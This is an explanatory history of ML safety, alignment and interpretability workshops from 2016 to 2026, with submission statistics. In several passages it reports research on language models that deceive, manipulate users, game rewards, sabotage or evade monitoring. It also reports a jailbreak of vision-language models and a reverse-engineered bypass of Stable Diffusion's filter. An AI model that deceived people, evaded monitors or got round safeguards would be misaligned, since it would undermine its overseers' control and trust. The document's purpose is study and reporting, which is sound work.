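In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A common way to add safety is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected harm, such as the number of collisions, below a fixed limit. This doesn't necessarily keep the agent safe during learning, since it may have to crash before it learns to avoid crashes.

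Agents can also forget which states are dangerous. A successful agent stops visiting these states, so they disappear from the recent experience it learns from, and it eventually repeats its catastrophic mistakes. In a 2016 NIPS workshop paper that Krakovna highlighted, Zachary Lipton and colleagues called this a "Sisyphean curse." They trained a second model to estimate how likely a state was to lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps, and used it to penalize the agent for approaching danger. At the Safe Machine Learning workshop, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested agents on simple grid worlds that weren't used in training. Combining several models helped, as did blocking actions that a classifier labeled catastrophic, but the two methods had different trade-offs between safety and performance. Both projects depend on estimates about unfamiliar states, where calibration is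 least reliable.

### Three papers and what followed

In a paper at Safe Machine Learning, Ryan Carey tested quantilizers, a method Taylor had proposed a few years earlier. An ordinary agent picks the highest-scoring action, which goes badly if the score is wrong. A quantilizer takes the actions that a trusted demonstrator might choose, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, the agent is at most ten times as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action, so actions the demonstrator almost never takes stay rare. Carey altered three standard tasks so that the reward the agent observed differed from the true reward. The quantilizer did not exploit the difference, and on all three tasks it earned more true reward than an ordinary agent or one that only imitated the demonstrator. Developers rarely use quantilizers by name, but when they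 train language models on human feedback, they often penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which guards against the same problem.

AutoAttack, a poster at ICML's 2020 Uncertainty and Robustness workshop, dealt with unreliable claims about defences. Researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it themselves, and a weak or badly tuned attack made the defence look strong. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks that needed no tuning and counted an image as safe only if all four failed. They tested more than 50 published models and found lower robustness than originally reported in all but one case. ICML published the full paper in its main track that same year, so the workshop's main benefit was a specialist audience. AutoAttack has since become a standard test for image classifiers. It doesn't carry over directly to language models, because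 people attack those by writing new text, which has no obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel.

In 2021, Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues presented an alignment paper, "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning," at the same workshop series. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but was pursuing the wrong goal. A later version appeared in ICML's main track in 2022 as "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning," and alignment researchers now call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

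### Two readings of the period

CSER hoped that regular workshops would "embed safety in the wider field," and some evidence suggests that the technical framing helped. Engineers, aviation researchers and security experts spoke at the same events as alignment researchers. Goodfellow spoke about adversarial examples in Barcelona, and a year later he explained why they matter for aligning advanced agents. Krakovna had the impression after NIPS 2017 that near-term safety was now mainstream and that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream," though she was not a neutral observer, since she was a safety researcher and workshop organizer.

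The size of the Uncertainty and Robustness series doesn't show that safety researchers recruited anyone to the topic. Research on calibration and adversarial examples was growing for other reasons, and researchers would probably have written most of the series' hundred or so papers a year even if there had been no safety workshops.

The other reading, that the framing attracted people by leaving out the reasons for the work, is too strong for the period as a whole. Value alignment was the stated subject of Aligned Artificial Intelligence, and the Safe Machine Learning organizers warned of problems that could get worse as systems became more advanced. But the organizers' descriptions of these workshops did not mention human extinction. Someone could have attended all three editions of Uncertainty and Robustness without learning that some people considered its topics relevant to human survival.

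Two of the organizers eventually made the connection explicit, in a separate report rather than a workshop call. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked which existential risks AI might create over the next century and how current technical research could reduce them. Six months later, Critch had two co-authored papers at the Cooperative AI workshop, one about an assistant that serves several people at once and the other about inferring people's preferences from their irrational behaviour.

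The silence mattered less if the methods transfer to more capable systems. If a technique that makes an image classifier reliable also works for a far more capable agent, its inventor has helped with long-term safety, whatever the motive. Panellists at Safe Machine Learning agreed that interpretability would help with every safety problem, but they also heard a warning that near-term and long-term problems can need different solutions even when they are similar.

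Calibration is averaged over the inputs a model usually receives, so a model can be well calibrated on average while being confidently wrong about a few strange inputs. That may be acceptable in a medical classifier if strange scans are rare, but an agent that searches for whatever its reward model rates most highly will tend to find those inputs. Someone working only on classifiers has little reason to study this failure, so keeping the long-term concern out of view probably affected which problems people solved, as well as how they described them.

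## Workshops on language model safety and alignment, 2022 to 2026

Through 2021, workshop organizers who worried about human extinction mostly left it out of their calls for papers. The organizers of the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 made extinction risk a theme. They held the workshop online on 9 December, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next four years, safety workshops became more common and shifted their focus to language models, but most covered narrower subjects and few had "safety" in their titles.

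### The 2022 ML Safety Workshop

Three of the five organizers, Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna and Jacob Steinhardt, had run earlier safety workshops. The other two, Nicholas Carlini and Dawn Song, were security researchers. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists their four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness and monitoring went back to 2016, though monitoring now also included catching malicious use and finding abilities that developers hadn't intended. Alignment meant building models that represent hard-to-specify human values and pursue them safely. Systemic safety, the new area, meant using machine learning to reduce wider risks in how people handle AI, for example by defending against cyberattacks or helping public servants make better decisions.

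In their own announcement, the organizers connected these areas more directly to advanced AI. Monitoring included work on trojans (hidden triggers that make a network suddenly change its behaviour) and interpretability research that might reveal an advanced system's goals. Alignment included making agents corrigible, or willing to accept correction. The organizers also set aside half of a $100,000 prize fund for papers that explained their relevance to existential risk.

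The six invited speakers covered varied topics. Sharon Li spoke about distribution shift, Bo Li about trustworthy machine learning, Dorsa Sadigh about robots, and David Bau about editing what a model knows. David Krueger, who had written about existential risk with Andrew Critch, discussed why specifications fail. Sam Bowman, a language researcher, gave a talk called "What's the deal with AI safety?", which sounds like an introduction for newcomers.

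The posters were just as varied. Sumyeong Ahn and colleagues presented a better way to train classifiers on rare categories, a topic with no obvious connection to human extinction. Piersilvio De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested certified defences, which prove that no small change to an image can fool a model. They found that these defences were both less accurate and less robust than defences without a proof.

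Other posters dealt with central problems in alignment. Alex Turner and colleagues studied an agent that starts with a rough objective and will learn the true one later. They showed that it should balance its score on the rough objective against its ability to do a range of other tasks later. A cleaning robot that follows this rule has a reason not to smash a vase, even if nobody has mentioned vases, because smashing it would rule out later tasks that need one. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate challenged the "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. They proved that some natural tasks, including ones that call for avoiding risk, can't be expressed that way. This complicates alignment because developers often train language models on such a reward.

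The organizers believed theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risk. Long-term concerns were not new, since MIRI researchers and CSER had helped organize the 2016 workshops and Aligned Artificial Intelligence had followed in 2017. But their organizers' descriptions of those earlier workshops had not mentioned extinction, so the claim seems right on that narrow point.

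It is less convincing for anyone who only read the conference website, where the organizers wrote that "long-term and long-tail safety risks will grow in importance" and did not mention existential risk. To a NeurIPS attendee browsing the programme, the description would have looked much like the one for Safe Machine Learning in 2019. The workshop was also one of the online events that NeurIPS scheduled a week after the in-person ones, so people at the in-person conference could not drop in from a nearby room.

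### How the subject divided

Parts of the ML Safety programme became separate workshops after 2022, as parts of the original reliability workshop had after 2016. None of the 58 workshop titles that Lin and colleagues announced for NeurIPS 2023 contained "safe" or "alignment", but the workshops included ones on backdoors (also called trojans), the robustness of foundation models and multi-agent security.

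**Social responsibility.** The 2023 list also included the first workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, or SoLaR, which returned in 2024. Its organizers brought together people who work on fairness and people who work on alignment more deliberately than most. SoLaR's *List of accepted papers* shows invited talks on robustness, law, interpretability, culture and the British government's trials of AI's effects on society. The panel included Yoshua Bengio, who had become a prominent voice on extinction risk, and Margaret Mitchell, best known for work on AI ethics. Of the six papers that the organizers picked for talks, one was about fairness and another reported that manipulation and deception emerge in language models trained on user feedback. A third reported a failure to find images that jailbreak one vision-language model (get it to ignore its safety training) and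 also work on others.

In 2024, ICLR hosted a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models, ICML hosted one on next-generation AI safety, and NeurIPS hosted two in December, Safe Generative AI and Red Teaming GenAI. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone else does. Javier Rando and colleagues had presented an example in a poster at a 2022 workshop, where they easily bypassed the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. They reverse-engineered the filter and found that it tried to block sexual content but ignored violence and gore. Its developers had documented it so poorly that users couldn't have known this. By 2026, language model security was established enough for NeurIPS to accept a workshop on its theory and fundamental limits.

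**Pluralistic alignment.** If alignment means doing what people want, it matters which people. Developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of answers, so that the difference between two answers' scores reflects how often raters prefer one to the other. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a gentle one. In the standard model, the blunt answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Even though the training has worked as designed, a language model that only maximizes this score gives everyone the blunt answer, including the 40 people who preferred the gentle one.

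NeurIPS hosted the first workshop on this problem in 2024 and ICML the second in 2026. The ICML organizers proposed training for several objectives at once and borrowing from how institutions build consensus. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues had presented related work at the 2022 workshop, a survey of roughly 1,000 American workers. Respondents disagreed about moral questions such as abortion but generally favoured letting society settle them through democracy, expert debate or long reflection. Most still did when told to imagine that the process had gone against them. Support weakened in response to questions designed to undermine it, for instance by having the respondent's opponents make the decision, so it isn't clear how much an AI developer could rely on this agreement.

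"Bidirectional" in the title of ICLR's 2025 workshop Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment means that people also adapt to AI systems. NeurIPS accepted a workshop on a similar theme, Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems, for 2026. A system that changes users' preferences while learning them has no fixed target to match.

ICML held its first workshop on technical AI governance in 2025 and its second in 2026. The organizers define the field as technical analysis and tools that support AI governance, such as evaluations, safeguards and controls on who can access a model. For example, a law that requires companies to test for a dangerous ability is useful only if a working test exists. The organizers said that the field still lacked a consistent, dedicated venue. Technical governance is the closest successor to systemic safety, although the 2022 organizers mostly had in mind using machine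 learning to help institutions, while the governance workshops are mostly about tools for governing machine learning.

Agent safety was the fastest-growing subject in 2026. The workshop series Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond began at ICLR in April, followed by editions at ICML and NeurIPS. Song and her co-organizers explained for the April edition that agents make irreversible decisions in the real world, so a person who reads the output afterwards may be too late.

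Small errors also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to recover, completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The organizers of another ICML workshop, Failure Modes in Agentic AI, asked researchers to study such cascades systematically. They wanted precise definitions of each failure, the smallest set-up that reliably triggers it, diagnostics of the whole sequence of actions rather than only the final result, and fixes that others can verify.

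According to ICLR, the organizers of Agents in the Wild called it the first dedicated venue for the safety, security and trustworthiness of agents in the wild. But Salim and colleagues had listed Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents among the NeurIPS workshops of December 2024, sixteen months earlier. The claim holds only if "in the wild" distinguishes the later workshop from the earlier one. Organizers competing for a place on the programme have an incentive to make such claims.

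### Counting the safety workshops

Searching the published titles for relevant words is the simplest way to estimate what share of workshops are about safety and whether that share is rising. A broad search might count every title with a word beginning with safe-, secur-, align-, trust-, responsib-, reliab-, robust-, adversar- or govern-. A strict search might count only titles with a word beginning with safe-, such as "safety".

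*Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports 63 accepted workshops but lists 60. One of those was cancelled, which leaves 59 to search. For ICML 2026, Neu and Paquette listed 43 of the 44 workshops, and the conference website lists the other.

| Conference | Titles | Broad search | Share | Strict search | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 59 | 5 | 8.5% | 1 | 1.7% |
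| NeurIPS 2023 | 58 | 3 | 5.2% | 0 | 0% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 9 | 16.1% | 2 | 3.6% |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 0 | 0% |
| ICLR 2026 | 40 | 8 | 20.0% | 2 | 5.0% |
| ICML 2026 | 44 | 8 | 18.2% | 2 | 4.5% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 17 | 16.7% | 2 | 2.0% |

The share of NeurIPS workshop titles matching the broad search roughly doubled between 2022 and 2026, while the share matching the strict search barely changed. Because only a handful of titles match in any single year, the years are combined here. The broad search matches 8 of 117 titles (6.8%) in 2022 and 2023 together, and 26 of 158 (16.5%) in 2024 and 2026. This increase looks real, and nearly all of it had happened by 2024.

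It is less clear what changed. Of the 17 matches at NeurIPS 2026, six have a form of "trust" in the title and three more have "reliable". Their topics include quantum machine learning, clinical trials and whether one language model can judge another. If the search leaves out those two words, the count falls to nine titles, or 8.8%. Some of these nine are also doubtful, including one about the governance of academic conferences and another about how researchers communicate results in biomedicine.

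The third Agents in the Wild and a Workshop on Child Safety in AI are the only two titles on the NeurIPS list for 2026 that match the strict search. No title on the list refers to AI safety in general. The word "extinction" appears only in "AI & Science: Evolution or Extinction?"

Searching by title also misses relevant workshops. AI for Peace, which ICLR hosted in April and NeurIPS has accepted for its Paris site, is about the military use of machine learning, a serious safety concern by most definitions. The broad search finds Red Teaming GenAI only because its subtitle mentions adversaries. *Accepted Papers*, from a 2024 NeurIPS workshop on evaluating the broader impacts of generative AI, includes a talk called "Evaluating Refusal", about models declining requests, but neither search would find that workshop.

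A third method is to read the descriptions and judge each workshop by its purpose. For ICML 2026, a reasonable list would have six workshops: Agents in the Wild, Failure Modes in Agentic AI, Technical AI Governance Research, Trustworthy AI for Good, Pluralistic Alignment, and Mechanistic Interpretability, whose organizers gave safety as one of their reasons for studying how networks work. These six are 13.6% of the workshops, not far from the 18.2% found by the broad search, but the two lists have only four workshops in common. The strict search found two workshops, only one of which is among the six. The other is on compositional learning and has "Safety" in its subtitle, but there is no mention of safety in its description on the ICML website. The organizers of a workshop on "epistemic intelligence" listed AI safety and alignment among their main topics but put neither in the title.

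Safety workshops made up 5% to 18% of ICML's programme in 2026, depending on how "safety workshop" is defined.

### What the spread allowed

Narrower workshops let researchers work on problems that would have received one talk each at a general safety workshop. The organizers of Failure Modes in Agentic AI could ask for minimal triggers and comparable tests because all the submissions were about agents. A general call for papers attracts posters on topics as different as rare image categories and moral surveys, and their authors may have little to discuss with each other.

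Narrower workshops also let researchers from other fields take part in safety research without accepting any claims about extinction. The clearest example is fairness, an established community with its own organizers and methods that took up a safety topic. NeurIPS workshops on algorithmic fairness focused on causality and privacy in 2022, time in 2023, and metrics and evaluation in 2024. In April 2026, ICLR's fairness workshop was about alignment procedures and agents. Its organizers argued that fairness methods built for systems that make predictions no longer suffice for systems that plan and act.

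Trustworthy AI for Good, a workshop at ICML, was meant to bring safety researchers together with people in policy and social good who study what models do across whole populations. Its organizers said the safety community often studies a model as an individual system. NeurIPS has accepted a workshop of the same name for Paris. For the ICLR 2026 workshop in I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a long-running series on negative results, the organizers asked for alignment stress tests alongside failures of reasoning and efficiency. Alignment researchers would have presented these tests to people interested in failed experiments of every kind.

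Workshops also continued to cover general reliability. NeurIPS's *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data* (2025) listed jailbroken chatbots alongside shifting distributions and users who game algorithms. Its name and approach would have suited the 2016 workshops, though their example was the self-driving car rather than the chatbot.

### What it cost

As the number of workshops on related subjects grows, more of them are scheduled at the same time. At ICML 2026, the workshops on technical governance, agent failures, trustworthy AI for good and mechanistic interpretability all ran from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on 10 July. At ICLR, Agents in the Wild clashed with the workshop on fairness in alignment and agents on 26 April. The next day, a workshop called Agentic AI in the Wild clashed with one on trustworthy AI that had safety in agents among its six topics.

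The three sites of NeurIPS 2026 make this worse. Agents in the Wild will be in Sydney, the workshop on language model security in Paris, and the one on child safety in Atlanta. Anyone interested in attacks on agents will have to choose between the Sydney and Paris workshops.

Some people organize or speak at several workshops, because adding workshops doesn't increase the number of people able to do so. Song helped organize the ML Safety Workshop in 2022, the workshop on socially responsible foundation models in Mexico City in 2025, and Agents in the Wild in 2026. Sharon Li, a speaker in 2022, co-organized Agentic AI in the Wild. Workshop chairs already try to limit such repetition when they choose proposals, as Sui and colleagues did for ICLR 2025. Some overlap helps, because people who attend several workshops carry ideas between them. But a newcomer who hears the same speaker at two supposedly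 different workshops learns less about the field than they would expect from the programme.

Short schedules can also hurt reviewing. ResponsibleFM (2025), the website of the Mexico City workshop, lists a paper deadline of 3 November and a decision date of 7 November. Four days gave volunteers little time to read papers carefully, although less depended on their decisions because the workshop was non-archival and allowed submissions already under review elsewhere. Reviewers for ICLR's trustworthy AI workshop had up to 26 days.

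"Trustworthy" is probably the workshop label that has lost the most precision. In 2022, three NeurIPS workshops applied it to robots, embodied AI and machine learning in general. By 2026 it was also applied to quantum computing and the generation of long videos. ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists 144 accepted papers, 20 of them with short talks. One is about traffic forecasts and another is about the safety of language models in Thai cultural contexts. At least a dozen are about models that deceive, sabotage, game their rewards or evade monitoring, which are among the central worries of people concerned with existential risk. The organizers cited broad coverage as one difference from earlier workshops, and almost any paper on an AI failure seems to fit the workshop's scope.

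A vague word can be useful if it gets a paper on sabotage in front of someone who works on traffic. Judging by the schedule, this probably happened less than it could have. The workshop had two one-hour poster sessions for 124 posters. If the organizers divided the posters evenly, a visitor who wanted to see them all had less than a minute for each, and most people with so little time go to the posters they already understand.

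Another ICML 2026 workshop, Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: What Counts as Trustworthy?, was about this confusion. Its organizers argued that researchers who claim a property such as reliability should know what practitioners, policymakers and affected users mean by it, and should check whether the quantities they optimize are closely related to that meaning. For example, researchers may call a classifier "trustworthy" because its confidence is well calibrated, while a patient may want to know whether anyone will be held responsible for a mistake.

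The spread also left few workshops devoted to the question that the 2022 organizers had asked explicitly. Ideas from the literature on existential risk still appear on the programmes, sometimes as things to build. ICLR 2026 hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities, including its ability to improve itself. Writers on existential risk have long worried that people could lose control of such a process. The workshop's organizers asked how to evaluate and govern it, but their main question was how to lay the foundations for "powerful and reliable self-improving AI systems."

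## Interpretability workshops

One safety-related workshop, on mechanistic interpretability, has kept the same title since 2024, and each new edition has received more than twice as many papers as the previous one. Several of its organizers have worked at AI companies or safety non-profits. But other researchers had been running interpretability workshops at the same conferences since 2016, and most of them wanted explanations for people such as doctors and judges, not protection from advanced AI. Interpretability is therefore a good test of whether a safety community has mixed with an older one that studies a similar subject.

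### Explanations that people can use

ICML hosted the first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning in New York on 23 June 2016, the same day as Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists the organizers as Been Kim of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM. *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) lists among the invited speakers the economist Susan Athey, the psychologist Jacob Feldman and Percy Liang, who also helped organize the reliability workshop.

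Adrian Weller, another of the reliability organizers, soon joined the three founders. He edited the 2017 workshop's papers with them (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, 2017) and moderated that year's panel (ICML, *Panel Discussion*, 2017). He was still an organizer in 2020, when the workshop reached its fifth edition (Weller, Xiang and colleagues, *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, 2020). The early safety and interpretability workshops therefore shared some people, though they had different purposes.

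The description of ICML's 2017 *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* mentions doctors choosing treatments, judges choosing prison sentences and executives deciding which markets to enter, all of whom increasingly relied on predictions from models whose reasoning they couldn't follow. A good explanation would help them decide when to trust a prediction, so the topics included both algorithms and the psychology of how people learn concepts.

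Kim also organized Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems at NIPS in December 2016, with Andrew Wilson and William Herlands. They hoped that people could use models to learn about the world, for example by studying a crime model to find out how one cluster of crimes affects later ones. There, Finale Doshi-Velez argued that asking for interpretability was as vague as asking for "good predictions" (abstract in NIPS, 2016). She wanted researchers to break interpretability down into specific goals and test each one separately.

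Rich Caruana's talk at the same workshop gave a concrete example of a usable explanation. He used generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature of a patient, plus a few for pairs of features. For a model that predicts death from pneumonia, this looks roughly like:

log-odds of death = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(blood pressure) + *f*₃(asthma) + …

A doctor can plot each term and check whether it makes sense. In Caruana's data, the asthma term lowered the predicted risk of death. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively, so more of them survived. A term of −0.3, for example, would multiply the odds of death by about 0.74, lowering a 10% risk to 7.6%. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might then send home people who needed that intensive care. Because the asthma term is separate, a doctor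 who notices the problem can remove it.

The method still depends on someone noticing. *Is interpretability for control or for science*, an essay that discusses this case, argues that older interpretability methods have had limited practical use largely because too few experts can interpret the results.

### Reverse-engineering a network

A large neural network has no separate term for a factor such as asthma that can be plotted. Mechanistic interpretability researchers therefore examine its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it produces while processing an input). ICML (2024) describes their aim as reverse-engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms that people can understand, often by finding "circuits," or groups of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour.

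One early example is the curve detector, a neuron in an image classifier that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. Later organizers used it to illustrate their websites. Researchers traced the weights leading into the neuron and found that neurons detecting short lines along the curve increased its activity, while those detecting lines across the curve reduced it. They then set the weights of another network by hand in the same pattern, and its neurons also detected curves.

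Caruana's explanation helps a doctor use one model, whereas the curve detector helps a researcher understand how a network works and is of little direct use to a doctor. Safety researchers have a particular reason to want the second kind of explanation, because they can't rely on a deceptive model's account of its own reasoning but may be able to find the deception in its computations. NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025) listed detecting "sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior" among the things that people can't yet do well.

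Most neurons are harder to interpret than curve detectors, partly because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition. For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions by pointing them in directions 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. The network can recover the correct strengths by setting negative readings to zero. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for untangling superposition, are trained to find a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct any given activation.

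Even a convincing description of a feature or circuit may be wrong, so researchers also intervene on the network. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome," the copied activation probably carries information about the landmark. Testing explanations this way addresses part of what Doshi-Velez asked for in 2016.

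### From Vienna to Seoul

Mechanistic interpretability got its own workshop at ICML in 2024. The table gives the official and organizers' figures for its three editions.

| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Vienna, 27 July 2024 | San Diego, 7 December 2025 | Seoul, 10 July 2026 |
| Paper deadline | 29 May 2024 | 22 August 2025 | 8 May 2026 |
| Organizers | 7 | 12 | 6 |
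| Submissions | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Growth since last edition | – | 2.24 times | 2.50 times |

The seven organizers in 2024 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and Max Tegmark of MIT. They thought researchers in industry and academia were working separately, using different terms and notation for similar ideas, and wanted to bring the two groups together. David Bau, Asma Ghandeharioun and Chris Olah gave talks. The organizers accepted 93 papers, a few of which won prizes. Anyone with a workshop ticket could attend, but the evening social was by invitation only.

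In their call for papers, the organizers invited work on circuits and superposition, as well as negative results, software and coding tutorials. They also asked whether mechanistic methods could beat simpler ones in a "fair fight" on a practical task, such as preventing jailbreaks. They acknowledged the common criticism that researchers in the field chose easy toy problems.

The 2025 organizers involved more of the older interpretability community. In *Reminder* (2025), an issue of their newsletter, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, they called their scope "expanded" and invited any work that helps people understand models. Kim, who had helped start both 2016 workshops, gave a keynote alongside Olah, by then at Anthropic, and Sarah Schwettmann of the research non-profit Transluce. One of the organizers, Julius Adebayo, had worked with Kim on a 2018 paper about saliency maps,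 which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relies on. They randomized the network's weights and found that some methods still produced similar maps, so a map could look convincing without explaining anything.

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended in San Diego, about six times as many as attended Safe Machine Learning in 2019. But the figure comes from the organizers' own proposal for the next edition, which high attendance would support, and they don't explain how they counted.

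ICML's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) lists a smaller team of six: Nanda, Andrew Lee, Andy Arditi, Anna Soligo, J Rosser and Iván Arcuschin. Only Nanda had helped organize all three editions. Adebayo and Sarah Wiegreffe, who had studied interpretability in language processing, were no longer on the team, so it had fewer links to older kinds of interpretability.

### Pragmatic or ambitious?

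Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 programme around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches." The pragmatic side judges a method by whether it helps with a real task, even if it explains only part of what a model does. The ambitious side wants a faithful and fairly complete account of how a model works.

Probes show where the two sides differ. A linear probe takes a list of activations *h*, computes *w*·*h* + *b*, and flags the input if the result is above a threshold. Researchers choose *w* and *b* using labelled examples. At a 2025 interpretability workshop, Alex McKenzie presented probes for detecting high-stakes interactions, according to ICML's schedule. A pragmatist would consider such a probe a success if it catches dangerous conversations more accurately, or with less computation, than another model that reads the text.

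A proponent of ambitious interpretability would object that the probe only finds a pattern that correlated with the label in the examples. It doesn't show how the model uses the pattern, so nobody knows when the correlation will fail. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, a report on a research workshop about physics and AI safety, makes a similar objection to probing and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). The report also describes a search for statistical guarantees about what models can do and how they fail, which might still hold as AI systems grow.

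The disagreement depends on whether partial tools fail on exactly the cases that matter most, such as a model that has learned to hide what it is doing, and whether anyone can achieve a much fuller understanding before people rely on far more capable models. The pragmatic side's advantage is that others can check its progress now, but only against failures they already know how to produce. Pragmatists are also closer than the ambitious side to the organizers of the 2016 workshops, because they ask what an explanation is for.

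### How fast submissions grew

Submissions to the mechanistic interpretability workshop rose from 143 to 801 in about two years, or 5.6 times. Measured between paper deadlines, which were 709 days apart, the doubling time is:

709 × ln 2 / ln(801/143) ≈ 285 days, or a little over nine months

Growth also sped up. The doubling time fell from almost 13 months between the first two editions to 6–7 months between the last two. At their latest growth rate, ICLR's submissions double in about 16 months.

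The 2026 program chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), also compared the workshop with major AI conferences in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* and found that all of them were growing roughly exponentially. Two more doublings would give the workshop about 3,200 submissions, nearly as many as ICLR received in 2022. At the average growth rate so far, it would reach that number in late 2027. Some researchers have already proposed a separate interpretability conference. But three editions are too few to establish a trend, and some of the growth may come from authors submitting papers they had already written for other venues. The 2026 deadline was two days after the one for the NeurIPS main track, and *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, 2026) welcomed papers under review there.

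AI tools that make papers easier to write probably contributed as well. The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The number of these submissions grew from about 13 to about 192, which accounts for roughly 27% of the total increase. Most of the growth came from submissions with several authors, which increased more than fourfold.

Arditi and colleagues ran every paper and review through Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used on its position papers. Single-author papers and papers by people who were first author on more than one submission contained more text that Pangram classified as AI-generated. One person was first author on six papers. The chairs desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions, each only after a chair had read it and found an incomprehensible abstract or egregious made-up citations.

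Papers that appeared to be mostly AI-written were accepted much less often. In over 90% of the spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text as AI-written. Pangram only detects a style of writing, so this doesn't mean that their authors did the research without AI. Its results may also count against people who use AI to improve their English, whatever the quality of their research.

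The reviews are arguably a bigger problem. Almost all of them appeared to be human-written in 2024, but by 2026 half contained some text flagged as AI-written and 17% were flagged throughout. The chairs compared reviews of 24 heavily AI-generated papers that each had one review that appeared to be AI-written and one that appeared to be human-written. The reviews that appeared to be AI-written gave recommendation scores 1.38 points higher on average. If one of a paper's three reviews is AI-written, that would raise its average score by almost half a point.

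The sample is small, and reviewers who use AI to write reviews may be more lenient for other reasons. Still, each comparison involves a single paper, so differences in quality between papers can't explain the result. The chairs suggested publishing all authors' names after review, even for rejected papers, as ICLR already does. Someone from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* replied that the journal had begun limiting how many papers each author may submit, after single-author submissions rose thirteenfold in a year.

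### What was the 2026 paper acceptance rate?

The workshop received 801 submissions and had roughly 200 places for in-person posters in Seoul, enough for about 25% of submissions. That is close to the 26.6% acceptance rate for ICML's main track, but the workshop's decision email reportedly gave its acceptance rate as 44%.

Virtual posters almost certainly explain the gap. Arditi and colleagues write that when area chairs judged a paper good enough but had no space for it, they accepted it as a virtual poster instead of rejecting it. The 25% is therefore the share of submissions that could be presented in person, not the share that the workshop accepted.

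The chairs don't state how many virtual posters there were, but 44% of 801 submissions is about 352 papers, which would leave roughly 150 virtual posters after subtracting the other 200 accepted papers. If the email counted only the 742 papers that got past desk rejection, the number would be about 125. Desk rejections alone can't explain the 44% without virtual posters, because 200 is still only 27% of 742. The total would have to be about 455 for 200 papers to make up 44%, and nothing suggests that the chairs left out that many submissions.

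The workshop's 25% acceptance rate is similar to that of ICML's main track only by coincidence, because it was set by the size of the room, whereas the main track's rate reflects reviewers' judgments of the papers. Even the workshop's higher figure of 44% was well below its 2024 rate of 65%, when it accepted 93 of 143 papers. Authors in the virtual tier could list an accepted paper but had less chance to meet people, which is a large part of a workshop's purpose.

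### Who takes part now

Nobody has published a breakdown of the 600 attendees in San Diego, so the speakers, organizers and authors are the best evidence of who takes part. Kim's keynote shows that some members of the older community came, but many others had their own venues. In a talk on the field's history, Wiegreffe (2024) dated the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language-processing models, to November 2018, and the first interpretability track at a major language-processing conference to July 2020. Language-processing researchers had a route to formal publication four years before the first mechanistic interpretability workshop. BlackboxNLP (2026) announced a ninth edition for this year, with a special track on whether interpretability results are reproducible.

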